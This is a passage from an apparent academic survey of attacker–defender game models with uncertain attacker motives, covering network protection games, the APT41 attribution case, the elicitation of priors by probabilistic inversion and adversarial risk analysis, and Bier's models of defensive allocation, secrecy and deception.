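Before any attack, the probability of sabotage at the grid is 0.80. If the defender sees theft at the bank, w must be above 5/14, and the probability of sabotage at the grid falls to 0.44/0.64, or about 0.69. If the defender sees sabotage at the bank, the probability of sabotage at the grid rises to 1. If the attacker's tactics at the two targets were independent, this probability would stay at 0.80 in both cases. Assuming independence also gives a 7% chance that the attacker sabotages the bank and steals from the grid, which no value of w would produce.

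The link between the targets' payoffs matters even if the attacker strikes only once. With equal protection at both targets, and failed attacks worth nothing, grid sabotage is the best of the four options when w is below 7/17, and bank theft is the best above that. The grid's attack probability is therefore 0.41. If the defender instead draws a separate, independent w for each target, each target's payoffs keep the same distribution, but the grid's attack probability falls to 0.24. With a shared w, grid sabotage is most attractive to the attackers who care least about the bank's money. Independent draws often pair a high value for grid sabotage with a high value for bank theft, and the attacker then usually chooses the bank.

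This is the failure of independence mentioned earlier. A defender who assigns a separate distribution to each target cannot represent the link between their payoffs. The defender can instead draw the motive first, calculate every payoff from it, and then forecast by simulation as before. If the defender is unsure of the scores as well as the weight, both can be drawn anew for each simulated attacker.

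The example also shows that a few attacks can reveal little about an attacker's motive. Theft at the bank and sabotage at the grid are consistent with every w from 0.36 to 0.8, so the attacker might care mostly about disruption or mostly about money. Attacks on targets with other scores could narrow the range if w stays the same.

### Attackers who want damage and attackers who want access

An attacker's motive can also affect which parts of a network it attacks. Garnaev, Baykal-Gürsoy and Poor (2014) consider a defender who does not know an intruder's motive in *Incorporating attack-type uncertainty into network protection*. The intruder may want to do as much damage as possible, for example by stealing credit card numbers, or may only want to get in somewhere, perhaps to take over machines for a later attack on someone else. Concentrating protection on the most valuable nodes makes it easier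 for an infiltrator to enter through the others, but protecting every node leaves less protection for the valuable ones.

*Cost-Efficient Network Protection Games Against Uncertain Types of Cyber-Attackers* (Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy, 2022) adds a cost for using defensive resources. Node i has value C_i. The defender puts a share x_i of the available resources there, and an attack on the node succeeds with probability 1 − d_i x_i, where d_i measures how effective defence is at that node. A damage-seeking attacker tries to maximise the probability of success multiplied by C_i, while an infiltrator tries to maximise only the probability of success. The defender loses C_i if either attacker succeeds, and pays g_i for each unit of defence at node i.

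The two sides move simultaneously, and the defender knows only the probability of each type of attacker.

Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy (2021), in *Efficient Network Protection Games Against Multiple Types of Strategic Attackers*, had already solved the two games in which the defender knows the attacker's type. Against a damage-seeker, the defender protects only the nodes whose value is above some cutoff. Against an infiltrator, the defender protects either every node or none, because the infiltrator would be certain to succeed at any unprotected node. The defender protects none if the sum of g_i/(d_i C_i) over all nodes is greater than 1, because defence is then too expensive for the damage it prevents.

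When the defender does not know which type of attacker it faces, the two types have at most one target in common. Suppose the damage-seeker is willing to attack node 3, although nodes 1 and 2 are more valuable. Its expected damage from attacking node 3 must then be at least as high as from attacking either of the others, so attacks on node 3 must succeed more often. An infiltrator cares only about success, so it prefers node 3 to both. In general, the infiltrator never attacks a node more valuable than the least valuable node the damage-seeker attacks, and that node is the only one they can share. The proof uses only the attackers' best responses to a given defence, so the result would also hold if they had observed the defence first.

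Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy illustrate their model with five nodes and a 60% probability that the attacker is a damage-seeker. The first three columns of the table below show their figures, and the last two follow from their formulas when defence is cheap.

| Node | Value | Effectiveness of defence | Share of defence | Probability that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 70% | 0.38 | 0.73 |
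| 2 | 0.45 | 40% | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 45% | 0 | 1 |

The damage-seeker expects about 0.37 damage from any of the first three nodes and attacks only those. The infiltrator attacks nodes 4 and 5 and always succeeds. Someone reading the network's incident log might think a single erratic adversary was attacking both the best and the worst nodes.

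The cost of defence determines how many nodes the defender protects. Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy multiply baseline unit costs, from 0.12 to 0.22, by a coefficient that rises from 0% to 100%. The defender protects nodes 1 to 3 until the coefficient reaches 24.63%. Above that, by the formulas, the defender protects only nodes 1 and 2 and leaves 44% of the resources unused. Above about 35%, the defender protects only node 1 and uses 14% of the resources.

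The defence in the table is the same one the defender would choose if the attacker were certain to be a damage-seeker, so the 40% chance of an infiltrator does not change it. If defence is free, the formulas give the same plan until the probability of a damage-seeker falls below about 52%. At that point, guarding nodes 4 and 5 becomes as worthwhile as guarding the others, and their combined share of the defence jumps from zero to 18%. The infiltrator's probability of success drops from 1 to 0.95.

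Garnaev and colleagues found such jumps in their earlier model, which had no defence costs. They conclude that a small change in the probability of each type can greatly alter the defender's policy near certain thresholds but has little effect elsewhere. A defender who estimates that probability from past incidents should therefore check whether it lies near a threshold before putting much effort into refining it.

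In all these models the attacker's type is fixed before play begins. Garnaev, Baykal-Gürsoy and Poor (2015), in *How to deal with an intelligent adversary*, instead let the adversary choose between maximal damage and reconnaissance, then plan the intrusion accordingly. They find that such an adversary may feint to draw protection away from the nodes it intends to attack. This makes its motives harder to infer, because an attack may be meant to disguise them. The defender also can't treat the probability of each purpose as a fixed prior, since the adversary's choice of purpose may depend on the defence.

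### APT41: espionage and theft under one label

The security company Mandiant assesses with high confidence that the hackers known as APT41 are a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group that also commits crimes for personal gain. Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation* traces the group to 2012, when members were mainly attacking video game companies for money. From 2014 it ran espionage and financial operations side by side. In one case it was trying to steal data from a healthcare organisation while trying to infect a game studio with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

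The group's usual method was to create and sell in-game currency, and at another company it generated tens of millions of dollars' worth in under three hours. At the game studio it tried ransomware instead, and Mandiant suggests this was because it could not turn the studio's currency into money. If so, the group wanted money in both cases and changed tactics because the reward available from the target was different.

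However, theft from a game company does not prove that the group only wanted money. The group also took digital certificates from game studios and used them to make its malware look like legitimate software, including in operations against targets outside the games industry. According to Mandiant, it developed skills in the games industry that it later used to insert malicious code into other companies' software updates. Liu and colleagues point out that attackers with very different intentions can carry out the same attack, so the attack alone does not identify the intention.

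The group's working hours suggest different aims at different targets. Mandiant found that the group was most active at game companies between 18:00 and 07:00 Chinese time, and at other targets between 14:00 and 22:00. This would fit people who spy as a day job and steal in their spare time. But the hours come from years of pooled data, the two ranges overlap, and the group compiled some of its criminal malware during its espionage hours. Different people working different shifts could also produce a similar pattern.

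Mandiant identified two online personas behind APT41 and did not know how many other people were involved. Some analysts may have divided the activity differently, since a threat-group catalogue kept by ETDA, a Thai government agency, lists twelve names for APT41, including two from one company, Symantec. Shared malware is weak evidence that one group is responsible, because at least 14 Chinese espionage groups have used one of APT41's main tools. Mandiant found stronger evidence in an email address that appeared in both an espionage campaign against a Taiwanese newspaper in 2016 and an attack on a cryptocurrency exchange in 2018.

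US indictments give some evidence against a neat division into spies and thieves. In *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* (2020), the US Department of Justice describes charges against two sets of Chinese defendants. It accuses two men of hacking technology companies and stealing from game companies. It accuses three others, who worked at a company called Chengdu 404, of breaking into government networks in India and Vietnam and of a ransomware attack on an anti-poverty charity. No court had tested these allegations. The charges also don't show that the two men were spying, because the department calls the game scheme "an additional way to make money", which implies that they hacked the technology companies for profit too.

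Prosecutors nevertheless inferred motive from the choice of targets. At the US Department of Justice's *National Security Division Press Conference* (2020), the acting US attorney Michael Sherwin argued that "a hacker for profit is not going to hack a pro-democracy group". He treated such targets as circumstantial evidence that the defendants were also proxies for the Chinese government, but acknowledged that the indictments did not allege state sponsorship.

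In terms of the earlier example, Sherwin argues that the target's money score is near zero, so its attacker must care about something else. But a client's fee would raise that score. Mandiant judges with moderate confidence that APT41's members are contractors, and one of the two personas had advertised hacking services online. A contractor who cares only about money would attack a pro-democracy group if a government paid enough. The choice of target is then evidence of what the client wants, but only weak evidence of the hacker's own motive. The same ambiguity may arise with Jewelbug, another suspected Chinese espionage group. *Researchers Link Suspected Chinese APT to Hack-for-Hire Operations* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Broadcom have found possible links between that group and both hacking for hire and cryptocurrency fraud.

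## Where does the distribution come from?

Past attacks usually give a defender too little evidence to build a prior. Wang's *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) points out that several databases record terrorist attacks, but the severe attacks that matter most are rare, and existing statistical studies had not tried to infer attackers' preferences. *Estimating Conditional Probabilities of Terrorist Attacks* (2012) observes that analysts also have little access to the adversary, so the estimates often come from experts. An analyst can ask experts to rank targets and then infer which motives would explain the ranking, or can model the attacker's decision and simulate it.

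### Scores and weights

Both approaches can start from a list of attributes that an attacker might value, such as casualties, property damage and symbolic importance. The analyst scores each target from 0 to 1 on every attribute. With M attributes, the attacker's payoff from a successful attack on target n is then a weighted sum:

U(n) = W₁ × a₁(n) + W₂ × a₂(n) + … + W_M × a_M(n)

The scores a(n) are fixed numbers. The weights W are uncertain, but they are nonnegative and sum to 1. The bank and grid example had this form, with money and disruption as the attributes.

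As in that example, uncertain weights link the payoffs of different targets. Wang prefers them because directly writing down a joint distribution for many correlated payoffs could be extremely difficult.

The simplest prior on the weights is a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads probability over sets of numbers that sum to 1. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues suggest asking for the average of each weight and the variance of just one. For example, averages of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first weight, give Dirichlet parameters of 12, 7.2 and 4.8. This is quick, but it also fixes the standard deviations of the other two weights, at about 0.09 and 0.08, without asking anyone about them.

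### From rankings to weights

Many experts find weights hard to judge. According to *Probabilistic Inversion of Expert Judgments in the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, experts can be expected to assess only observable quantities, not a model's abstract parameters. Wang gives the example of someone who puts a high weight on population density without realising that Jersey City is denser than New York. The model would make Jersey City a prime target, a result that person would probably reject if asked to rank the two cities.

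Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, therefore ask experts only to rank targets by their appeal to the attacker. The ranking can be partial, such as the top five and bottom five. A technique called probabilistic inversion then works backwards to the weights:

1. Choose a starting distribution for the weights, usually one that treats every possible set as equally likely.
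2. Draw a large number of attackers from it, and work out how each would rank the targets.
3. Calculate the share of experts who put each target in each place.
4. Make some simulated attackers count for more and others for less, until their rankings match those shares.
5. If several adjustments would achieve this, use the one that changes the starting distribution least.

Step 5 measures change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If there are S simulated attackers and attacker s ends up with probability q(s), the method minimises Σ q(s) × ln(S × q(s)). The adjusted attackers form the prior, which the defender can use directly in the simulation that forecasts attacks.

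In the bank and grid example, an attacker who puts weight w on money prefers bank theft to grid sabotage when w is above 7/17. If w is initially uniform, 59% of simulated attackers prefer the bank. If three of four experts rank bank theft higher, the adjustment multiplies the probability of each attacker who prefers the bank by 0.75/0.59, or about 1.27, and the probability of each of the others by about 0.61. With equal protection at both targets, the probability of an attack on the grid falls from 0.41 to 0.25. Attackers with w = 0.45 and w = 0.95 both prefer the bank, so the ranking leaves them equally likely.

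### Allowing for motives nobody has listed

An attacker may care about something the analyst has left out. Wang and Bier allow for this by adding an unobserved attribute with its own uncertain weight. Each target's score on this attribute starts as an independent random number between 0 and 1. In their earlier work, *Target-Hardening Decisions Based on Uncertain Multiattribute Terrorist Utility*, the attribute lets every target have a positive attack probability if the defender is uncertain enough about the attacker. Without it, a target that scores badly on every listed attribute can have zero probability of attack.

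If the listed attributes cannot reproduce the experts' rankings, the method gives more weight to the unobserved attribute, which suggests that the list is incomplete.

Wang and Bier illustrate this with ten US urban areas and made-up rankings from two hypothetical experts. They first used two attributes, population and expected property loss from terrorism, then added yearly air departures and the daily traffic on each area's busiest bridge. The table shows the average weight on the unobserved attribute. The last column gives this weight before any rankings are used, assuming the flat starting distribution that Wang recommends when the defender has little prior knowledge.

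| Listed attributes | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Before any rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property loss and population | 31% | 40% | 33% |
| The same, plus air departures and bridge traffic | 24% | 18% | 20% |

Both experts' figures fell, but with a flat starting distribution the figure would fall from 33% to 20% even without any rankings, because more attributes share the weight. Compared with that baseline, only Expert 2's result suggests that the transport attributes filled a gap. Expert 1's figure went from slightly below the baseline to slightly above it.

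The rankings explain the difference. Expert 2's top four are Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and Houston, which is their order by air departures. Boston, which has the busiest bridge, is fifth, and Philadelphia, which has the quietest, is last. Expert 1 puts Houston last, although Houston exceeds Seattle on all four attributes. No set of weights on the listed attributes could produce that ranking, so the unobserved attribute must account for it. The study shows that the method can detect a missing attribute when an expert's ranking depends on one. The experts were invented, so the study provides no evidence about what terrorists want.

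The choice of attributes also affected the defence. Expert 1 ranked San Francisco above Washington, and San Francisco had more property at risk, but the model with two attributes gave Washington more protection. San Francisco has the smallest population of the ten areas. Adding flights and bridge traffic, which are both slightly higher in San Francisco than in Washington, reversed the order.

When there are few targets, the unobserved attribute gets some weight even if the list of attributes is complete, because scores and rankings could match by chance. In Wang's simulations with one listed attribute and one expert who follows it perfectly, this weight becomes negligible at about 15 targets. With only ten areas, an 18% weight is therefore weak evidence of a missing motive.

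### How far to trust the experts

Probabilistic inversion treats the share of experts who hold an opinion as the probability that it is true, so three experts out of four count the same as 300 out of 400. If the defender consults a single expert, who ranks bank theft above grid sabotage, the method rules out every attacker who prefers the grid. If the two targets are equally protected, the grid's attack probability then falls to zero. The unobserved attribute does not prevent this, because the method also discards any unobserved scores that contradict a unanimous ranking. An overconfident expert can therefore produce an overconfident prior without stating a probability.

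Wang's alternative, Bayesian density estimation, lets the defender limit the experts' influence. The defender must choose a number α and count the starting distribution as α experts, so with K real experts the starting distribution keeps α/(α + K) of the total weight. With α = 2, one expert who favours the bank lowers the grid's attack probability from 0.41 to 0.27, and four such experts lower it to 0.14.

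The two methods also treat disagreement differently. Wang invented five experts, some of whose rankings implied a high weight on population density and others a lower one. Bayesian density estimation produced a distribution with two peaks, one for each view. Probabilistic inversion put most of the probability between the peaks, because it uses only the share of experts who gave each target each rank and ignores which ranks came from the same expert. A defender who relied on probabilistic inversion here would plan mostly against an attacker whom none of the experts had described.

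Wang reports one trial with real people. The stand-ins for attackers were graduate students who knew about terrorism and came from countries where support for it is relatively common. They ranked eight attack scenarios. For one student, Wang compared probabilistic inversion with asking for weights directly. The two methods agreed on the three least attractive scenarios, but nerve agents and aerosol anthrax came out much higher under probabilistic inversion. The trial provided no way to tell which method was right.

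Probabilistic inversion has also been used outside security. Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses*, applied it to diseases that spread from animals to people. They checked that the experts' rankings were consistent and that the fitted model reproduced them. These checks are reasonable when the aim is to model the experts' own priorities. In security, the experts are guessing the attacker's priorities, so a model could reproduce their rankings perfectly and still be wrong about them.

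### Simulating the attacker's decision

David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis in 2009. In this method, the defender gets attack probabilities by simulating the attacker's decision, with random draws for the attacker's utilities and beliefs, instead of asking experts to rank targets.

Ríos Insua and colleagues work through a small case in which the attacker decides only whether to attack:

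1. Score a failed attack as 0 and a successful one as 1. Not attacking is worth some number u in between, so the attacker attacks if the perceived chance of success is greater than u.
2. The defender does not know u, and gives it a density that falls steadily from its peak at 0 to zero at 1. The average is 1/3.
3. The defender does not know the attacker's perceived chance of success either. It is uniform between 0.5 and 1 without a defence, and between 0.1 and 0.4 with one.
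4. A million simulated attackers give attack probabilities of 0.92 without the defence and 0.43 with it.

These results depend heavily on step 2. Making u uniform between 0 and 1 might seem just as natural a way to express ignorance, and it would change the attack probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25.

The defender could instead ask an expert for the attack probabilities directly. Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that breaking the question into parts gives more precise answers, and they report a variance of about 0.056 for direct judgements and about 0.000022 for their method. But the larger figure describes the range of answers an uninformed expert might give, while the smaller one is simulation error. Estimating a probability of 2/3 from 10,000 draws, as they did, gives a variance of 0.000022 however little the defender knows about the attacker, and more draws would reduce it further. The parts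 may well be easier to judge than the whole, but the comparison doesn't show that the forecast is more accurate, and Ríos Insua and colleagues left behavioural experiments to future work.

### Common knowledge and beliefs about beliefs

Adversarial risk analysis grew out of a dispute about what to assume players know. Harsanyi's lottery requires the prior over types to be common knowledge, meaning that all players know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, consider this unrealistic in security, where opponents hide information. Adversarial risk analysis advises only the defender and uses only the defender's beliefs.

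The idea goes back to Kadane and Larkey's *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), which explored how game theory would change if probabilities were treated as personal beliefs. Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that rejecting game theory's standard solutions meant "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that even when players do not expect complete rationality, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations about each other.

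For most security games, the dispute doesn't change the defender's plan. Banks and colleagues prove that when the attacker sees the defender's decision before acting, adversarial risk analysis and the Bayesian game give the same answer. The first averages the defender's payoff over attacks and the second over attacker types, but the averages are equal. The defender still needs a prior, but the attacker doesn't have to know or share it.

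The approaches can differ when the attacker cannot see the plan. The attacker then has to guess the coverage, and the defender must form a belief about that guess, which brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs. Level-k models limit this regress. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

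The point at which the defender stops reasoning about what the attacker expects can matter a great deal. In the earlier example with one guard, a successful attack on target 2 gains the attacker 4 and the defender loses 4, while a successful attack on target 1 gains the attacker V, which is uniform between 2 and 10. Suppose the attacker cannot see the coverage and assumes that the guard is equally likely to be at either target. The attacker then chooses target 1 whenever V is above 4, which happens with probability 0.75. A defender who expects this should always keep the guard at target 1, and the expected loss is then 1. But an attacker who anticipates that choice will attack target 2, and the defender will lose 4. Covering target 1 with probability 5/7 would have limited the expected loss to 2.86 against either attacker.

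Banks and colleagues suggest continuing until the defender has no more information to use, then assigning a distribution that expresses ignorance. The defender can also spread probability over several kinds of attacker reasoning, for example by assigning one-third each to level 0, level 1 and equilibrium play.

### Payoffs that vary and payoffs that are unknown

A prior can describe either payoffs that vary from one attack to the next or a fixed payoff that the defender does not know. Risk analysts call the first aleatory uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. The best plan for a single attack is the same in both cases, but the risk over repeated attacks differs.

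Under the best plan in the guard example, target 1 has an attack probability of about 15%. Suppose there are ten attacks and the defender never changes the plan. If V is drawn afresh each time, there is about an 80% chance that at least one attack falls on target 1. If V is fixed, there is a 15% chance that all ten do, and otherwise none do. The average number of attacks on target 1 is the same in both cases, but a fixed V makes a very bad run more likely. It also makes past attacks more useful for predicting the next one.

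In *Quantifying Mixed Uncertainties in Cyber Attacker Payoffs* (2015), Chatterjee, Halappanavar and colleagues argue that the two kinds of uncertainty need different mathematics. They accept a probability distribution for payoffs that vary over time. When the defender does not know how the payoffs arise, they prefer a probability box, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the payoff is below each possible value.

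For example, suppose V varies between attacks and is uniform over a range of width 4, but the defender knows only that the midpoint is between 5 and 7. The chance that V is below 6 is 75% if the range is 3 to 7, and 25% if it is 5 to 9. These are the box's bounds at 6. If the guard covers target 1 with probability 0.6, the attacker chooses it when V is above 6, so the probability of an attack there is between 0.25 and 0.75. The defender's expected loss is then between 2.8 and 3.6.

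In a real computer network, the payoff depends on several uncertain things. *Game Theory and Uncertainty Quantification for Cyber Defense Applications* (Chatterjee, Halappanavar and colleagues, 2016) links them in a chain of conditional probabilities that runs from the state of the system to the attacker's type given that state, both sides' actions, the system's next state and finally the attacker's payoff. Multiplying the probabilities along each path, then adding up the paths that end in the same payoff, gives the distribution of the payoff. Some links may be known only as intervals. *Propagating Mixed Uncertainties in Cyber Attacker Payoffs* (Chatterjee, Tipireddy and colleagues, 2016) explores two-phase simulation for such cases, using a made-up system. In simulations of this kind, an outer loop picks values for the unknown constants and an inner loop draws the quantities that vary. Each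 pass of the outer loop gives one distribution, and together these distributions show the bounds of the box.

Banks and colleagues take the opposite view and write that a Bayesian "should be comfortable making subjective probability assessments" about an opponent's utilities and resources. In the example, a Bayesian might treat the middle of the range as uniform between 5 and 7, which gives target 1 an attack probability of exactly 0.5. The defender can then compare plans by their expected loss, but the exact figure hides the arbitrary choice it depends on. Using the box avoids that choice, but the defender then needs another way to choose a plan, such as comparing worst cases.

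### When the choice of distribution decides the answer

Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, show how much can depend on one uncertain number, a coefficient e that measures an attacker's appetite for risk. A company chooses a security level from 0 to 9, and a hacker sees the choice before deciding whether to attack. Each extra level costs the company €50,000, and a successful attack costs it €7 million. The hacker gains €1.97 million from a success and loses €0.53 million from a failure. With e fixed at 1, level 8 is best for the company, because it cuts an attack's chance of success to 5% and the hacker stays away.

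Ekin and colleagues then drew 10,000 attackers, with e uniform between 0 and 2 and slightly different beliefs about the chance of success. Level 8 was the best choice against only 25% of them, compared with 42% for level 9 and 16% for level 7. When they optimised against the whole distribution, level 9 was best, and it remained best when they made the attacker's beliefs about success much more uncertain.

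The range for e largely explains this result. Under the paper's utility formula, an attacker who sees a 5% chance of success at level 8 will attack if e is above about 1.15. A uniform distribution from 0 to 2 puts 42% of attackers above that point, which makes the extra €50,000 for level 9 worth paying. A range from 0.9 to 1.1 has the same average but puts no attackers above that point, so level 8 would still be best if the chance of success stayed at 5%. An analyst should ask experts whether e could plausibly exceed 1.15, since the shape of the distribution below that point hardly affects the choice between levels 8 and 9.

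## How does not knowing the attacker's aims change what to protect and what to reveal?

A defender who is unsure what the attacker wants has to decide where to spend money and whether to let the attacker see where it went. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models both decisions for lasting investments, such as a stronger building, rather than for assignments drawn anew each day. Spending on a target lowers the probability that an attack there succeeds.

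With two targets, the model works as follows:

1. The defender loses d1 from a successful attack on target 1 and d2 from one on target 2. A failed attack costs nothing.
2. A successful attack is worth a1 or a2 to the attacker. The defender has only a prior over these values.
3. The defender's spending sets the success probabilities p1 and p2. Each extra dollar at a target lowers its probability by less than the last, and no finite sum lowers it to zero.
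4. The attacker sees p1 and p2, and attacks target 1 if a1·p1 exceeds a2·p2. Otherwise the attack falls on target 2.

The probability that target 1 is attacked is therefore the prior probability that a1/a2 exceeds p2/p1. Halving both success probabilities would halve the expected loss without changing either target's attack probability. Wang and Bier used this model for their ten cities and inferred the prior from rankings.

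In the illustrative examples of this model below, a1 and a2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and spending c on a target lowers the probability that an attack on it succeeds to e^(−c). One unit of spending thus cuts that probability from 1 to 0.37. If p1 is no greater than p2, the attacker chooses target 1 with probability p1/(2·p2).

### Deflection, hedging and excess security

Protecting one target makes the other relatively more attractive, and there is some evidence that real attackers respond this way. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) cites statistical work by Enders and Sandler, who found that terrorists shifted from skyjackings to kidnappings after airports installed metal detectors.

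Suppose the defender has one unit to spend, and the losses are d1 = 10 and d2 = 4.

| Share spent on target 1 | p1 | p2 | Attack probability at target 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 4.25 |
| 77% (best) | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 3.60 |
| 100% | 0.37 | 1 | 0.18 | 3.94 |

A defender who knew that a1 was five times a2 would spend everything on target 1, because the attacker would choose it under any split of the budget. Uncertainty makes it worth spending something on target 2. Bier (2005) criticises earlier models for recommending that defenders concentrate on one or a few assets. She argues that no one would spend a whole security budget on defending against smallpox, because the attackers may have no access to the virus or may fear an epidemic in their own communities.

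Hedging does not always mean protecting every target, though. If d2 were 1 instead of 4, the best plan would leave target 2 unprotected, even though it would have an 82% chance of being attacked. An attack there does so little damage that the defender prefers it to an attack on target 1. A target may also go undefended because the attacker probably has little interest in it. Bier applies the argument to a US formula that guaranteed every state 0.75% of federal terrorism preparedness grants, and adds that occasional small attacks could be a sign that the defence is working.

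The attacker's preferences can matter more than the defender's. In a similar model, Mathews and Lowenberg show that if the attacker is certain to value one of two targets more, the defender should protect that target more, even if the defender values the other one more.

Making a target more secure can also increase the defender's expected loss, even when the security is free. Suppose both targets are worth 10 to the defender, and an attack on target 2 succeeds half the time whatever the defender does. If p1, the probability that an attack on target 1 succeeds, is also 0.5, the expected loss is 5. Lowering p1 to 0.25 reduces the loss to about 4.4, but lowering it to zero brings the loss back to 5, because every attack then falls on target 2. A defender who could choose p1 freely would therefore leave target 1 slightly vulnerable, so that it draws some attacks and most of them fail.

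This cannot happen if the attacker's values are known to match the defender's. The attacker then chooses the target with the larger expected loss, and more protection at either target either lowers that maximum or leaves it unchanged.

### Separate owners, many targets and deterrence

In the next examples the defender has no fixed budget and minimises expected losses plus spending. Suppose two targets are each worth 10. A single defender responsible for both would spend 3.2 and let 20% of attacks succeed, for a total cost of 5.2. If each target had its own owner, they would spend 4.6 between them and let 10% succeed, for a total cost of 5.6. Each owner benefits from deflecting an attack to the other's target, so both spend more than is worthwhile for the pair.

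Bier and colleagues prove that central control is better in this sense for two identical targets. Bier suggests that better security at the US Postal Service may have pushed some risk onto private carriers such as Federal Express. She also argues that insurance could reduce overinvestment by building owners, because an insurer bears losses at many buildings and gains less from moving an attack from one to another. The result depends on protection at one target making the others worse off. Protecting a computer against viruses instead helps other users, so separate owners tend to spend too little.

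Protecting individual targets is hard to justify when there are many of them. With N identical targets worth 10 each, an extra unit of spending at any one of them saves at most 10/N, so a central defender should protect none of them once there are ten or more. Separate owners would still spend 2.3 each, regardless of the number of targets. With 100 targets, they would spend 230 in total to guard against a single attack that could do at most 10 in damage. An owner who spent nothing while the others kept spending would face about a 90% chance of attack.

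The argument assumes that the defender cannot tell which targets the attacker prefers, and that the cost of protecting each target doesn't depend on how many there are. Bier also considers adding one distinctive target, such as a capital city's water system among many small-town systems. If the attacker is more likely to choose it than any other single target, the defender eventually spends as if it were the only one that mattered. If the attacker is no more likely to choose it, then under certain conditions, and with enough other targets, the defender should leave it unprotected too. This can be true even if it is much more valuable than the rest.

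So far the attacker has always attacked something, but it may also have the outside option of not attacking. Let K be what the attacker gives up by attacking, including the cost of the attack and of any retaliation. The attacker then attacks only if a1·p1 or a2·p2 exceeds K. In the example with two equal targets and a single defender who protects them equally, the defender's best total spending rises from 3.2 at K = 0 to 4.6 at K = 0.1, which is enough to deter every attacker type. At K = 0.5, spending 1.4 deters every type, and at K = 1 no protection is needed. A better outside option for the attacker can therefore raise or lower the best level of spending.

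Bier interprets the increase in US security spending after September 11, 2001 in these terms, because the attacks showed that al-Qaeda had less to lose than people had thought. When there are too many targets to protect, she suggests raising K instead, either through better intelligence or through policies that give potential attackers more to gain from peace.

The attacker's resources may also be uncertain. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, makes success depend on both sides' effort. In his model, the best level of defence rises as the attacker's resources grow, then falls. If success is highly sensitive to relative effort, the defender may protect neither of two equal targets against a very well-resourced attacker.

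### Why the defender publishes the allocation

Bier and colleagues find that the defender in their model should make the allocation public. If the allocation is secret, the attacker has to guess it, so the actual spending can't influence where the attack falls. In the earlier example with losses of 10 and 4, a defender with a secret allocation spends 67% of the budget on target 1 and expects to lose 3.68. With a public allocation, the defender spends 77% on target 1 and expects to lose 3.60.

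Publishing its allocation cannot make this defender worse off, because it could always publish the one it would have chosen in secret. An attacker who had correctly anticipated that allocation would respond in the same way. The defender may do better by publishing a different allocation, but in the example the improvement is only about 2%.

As in the earlier security games, the gain depends on commitment. The attacker must believe that the defender will not move the money after announcing the plan. Under the public plan above, only 29% of attacker types choose target 1, and if their choices were already fixed, the defender would prefer to spend just 52% of the budget there. A promise not to move the money is easier to believe when it has been spent on reinforcing a building than when it funds a patrol.

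A defender with a bad allocation may prefer to keep it secret. Suppose political pressure forces the defender to spend the whole budget on target 2. The expected loss is 8.4 if the attacker sees this, but 4.5 if the attacker expects the sensible secret plan instead.

The case for publishing also assumes that the defender can divide spending finely, with diminishing returns. An air marshal is either on a flight or not, so Bier accepts that it makes sense to hide which flights have one. In the security games described earlier, the defender reveals the probability that each flight has a marshal but hides the day's random assignment. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies what happens when some of the actual deployment leaks.

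### When protection gives something away

A defender with private information can unintentionally reveal it by how they allocate resources. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) considers a defender who knows how vulnerable each site is and an attacker who does not. Protecting a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but may also reveal to the attacker that the site is weak.

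For example, suppose one of two equally valuable sites is weak, and the attacker does not know which. Without protection, an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 at the weak site and 0.5 at the strong one. Spending the whole budget on one site lowers its probability by 0.2, and spending half lowers it by 0.1. If the attacker knows that the defender always spends everything on the weak site, the attacker goes there and succeeds with probability 0.6. If the defender always splits the budget equally, the attacker has to guess and succeeds with probability 0.55 on average.

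Powell finds that secrecy generally matters more than fixing weak sites when those sites are at least as hard to improve as stronger ones. The defender then divides the budget the same way however vulnerable each site is, so the attacker learns nothing from seeing the spending. When weak sites are easier to improve, fixing them may matter more than secrecy. If spending the whole budget on the weak site lowered its figure by 0.4, the defender could spend five-sixths of the budget there and bring both sites to about 0.47. The attacker would know which site had been weak but couldn't use that knowledge, because the two sites would now be about equal.

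Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, study repeated encounters in which the defender has private information, such as the value of a target or the cost of defending it. In each period the defender chooses between short-term measures, such as patrols, and lasting investments, then tells the truth about the choice, lies or says nothing. In some of their numerical examples, certain defenders prefer to lie or say nothing even when telling the truth costs less, in order to resemble defenders whom the attacker has less reason to attack. If the attacker learns the true defences after each period, such a lie works only once. The examples show that deception can benefit a defender, but not how often it would.

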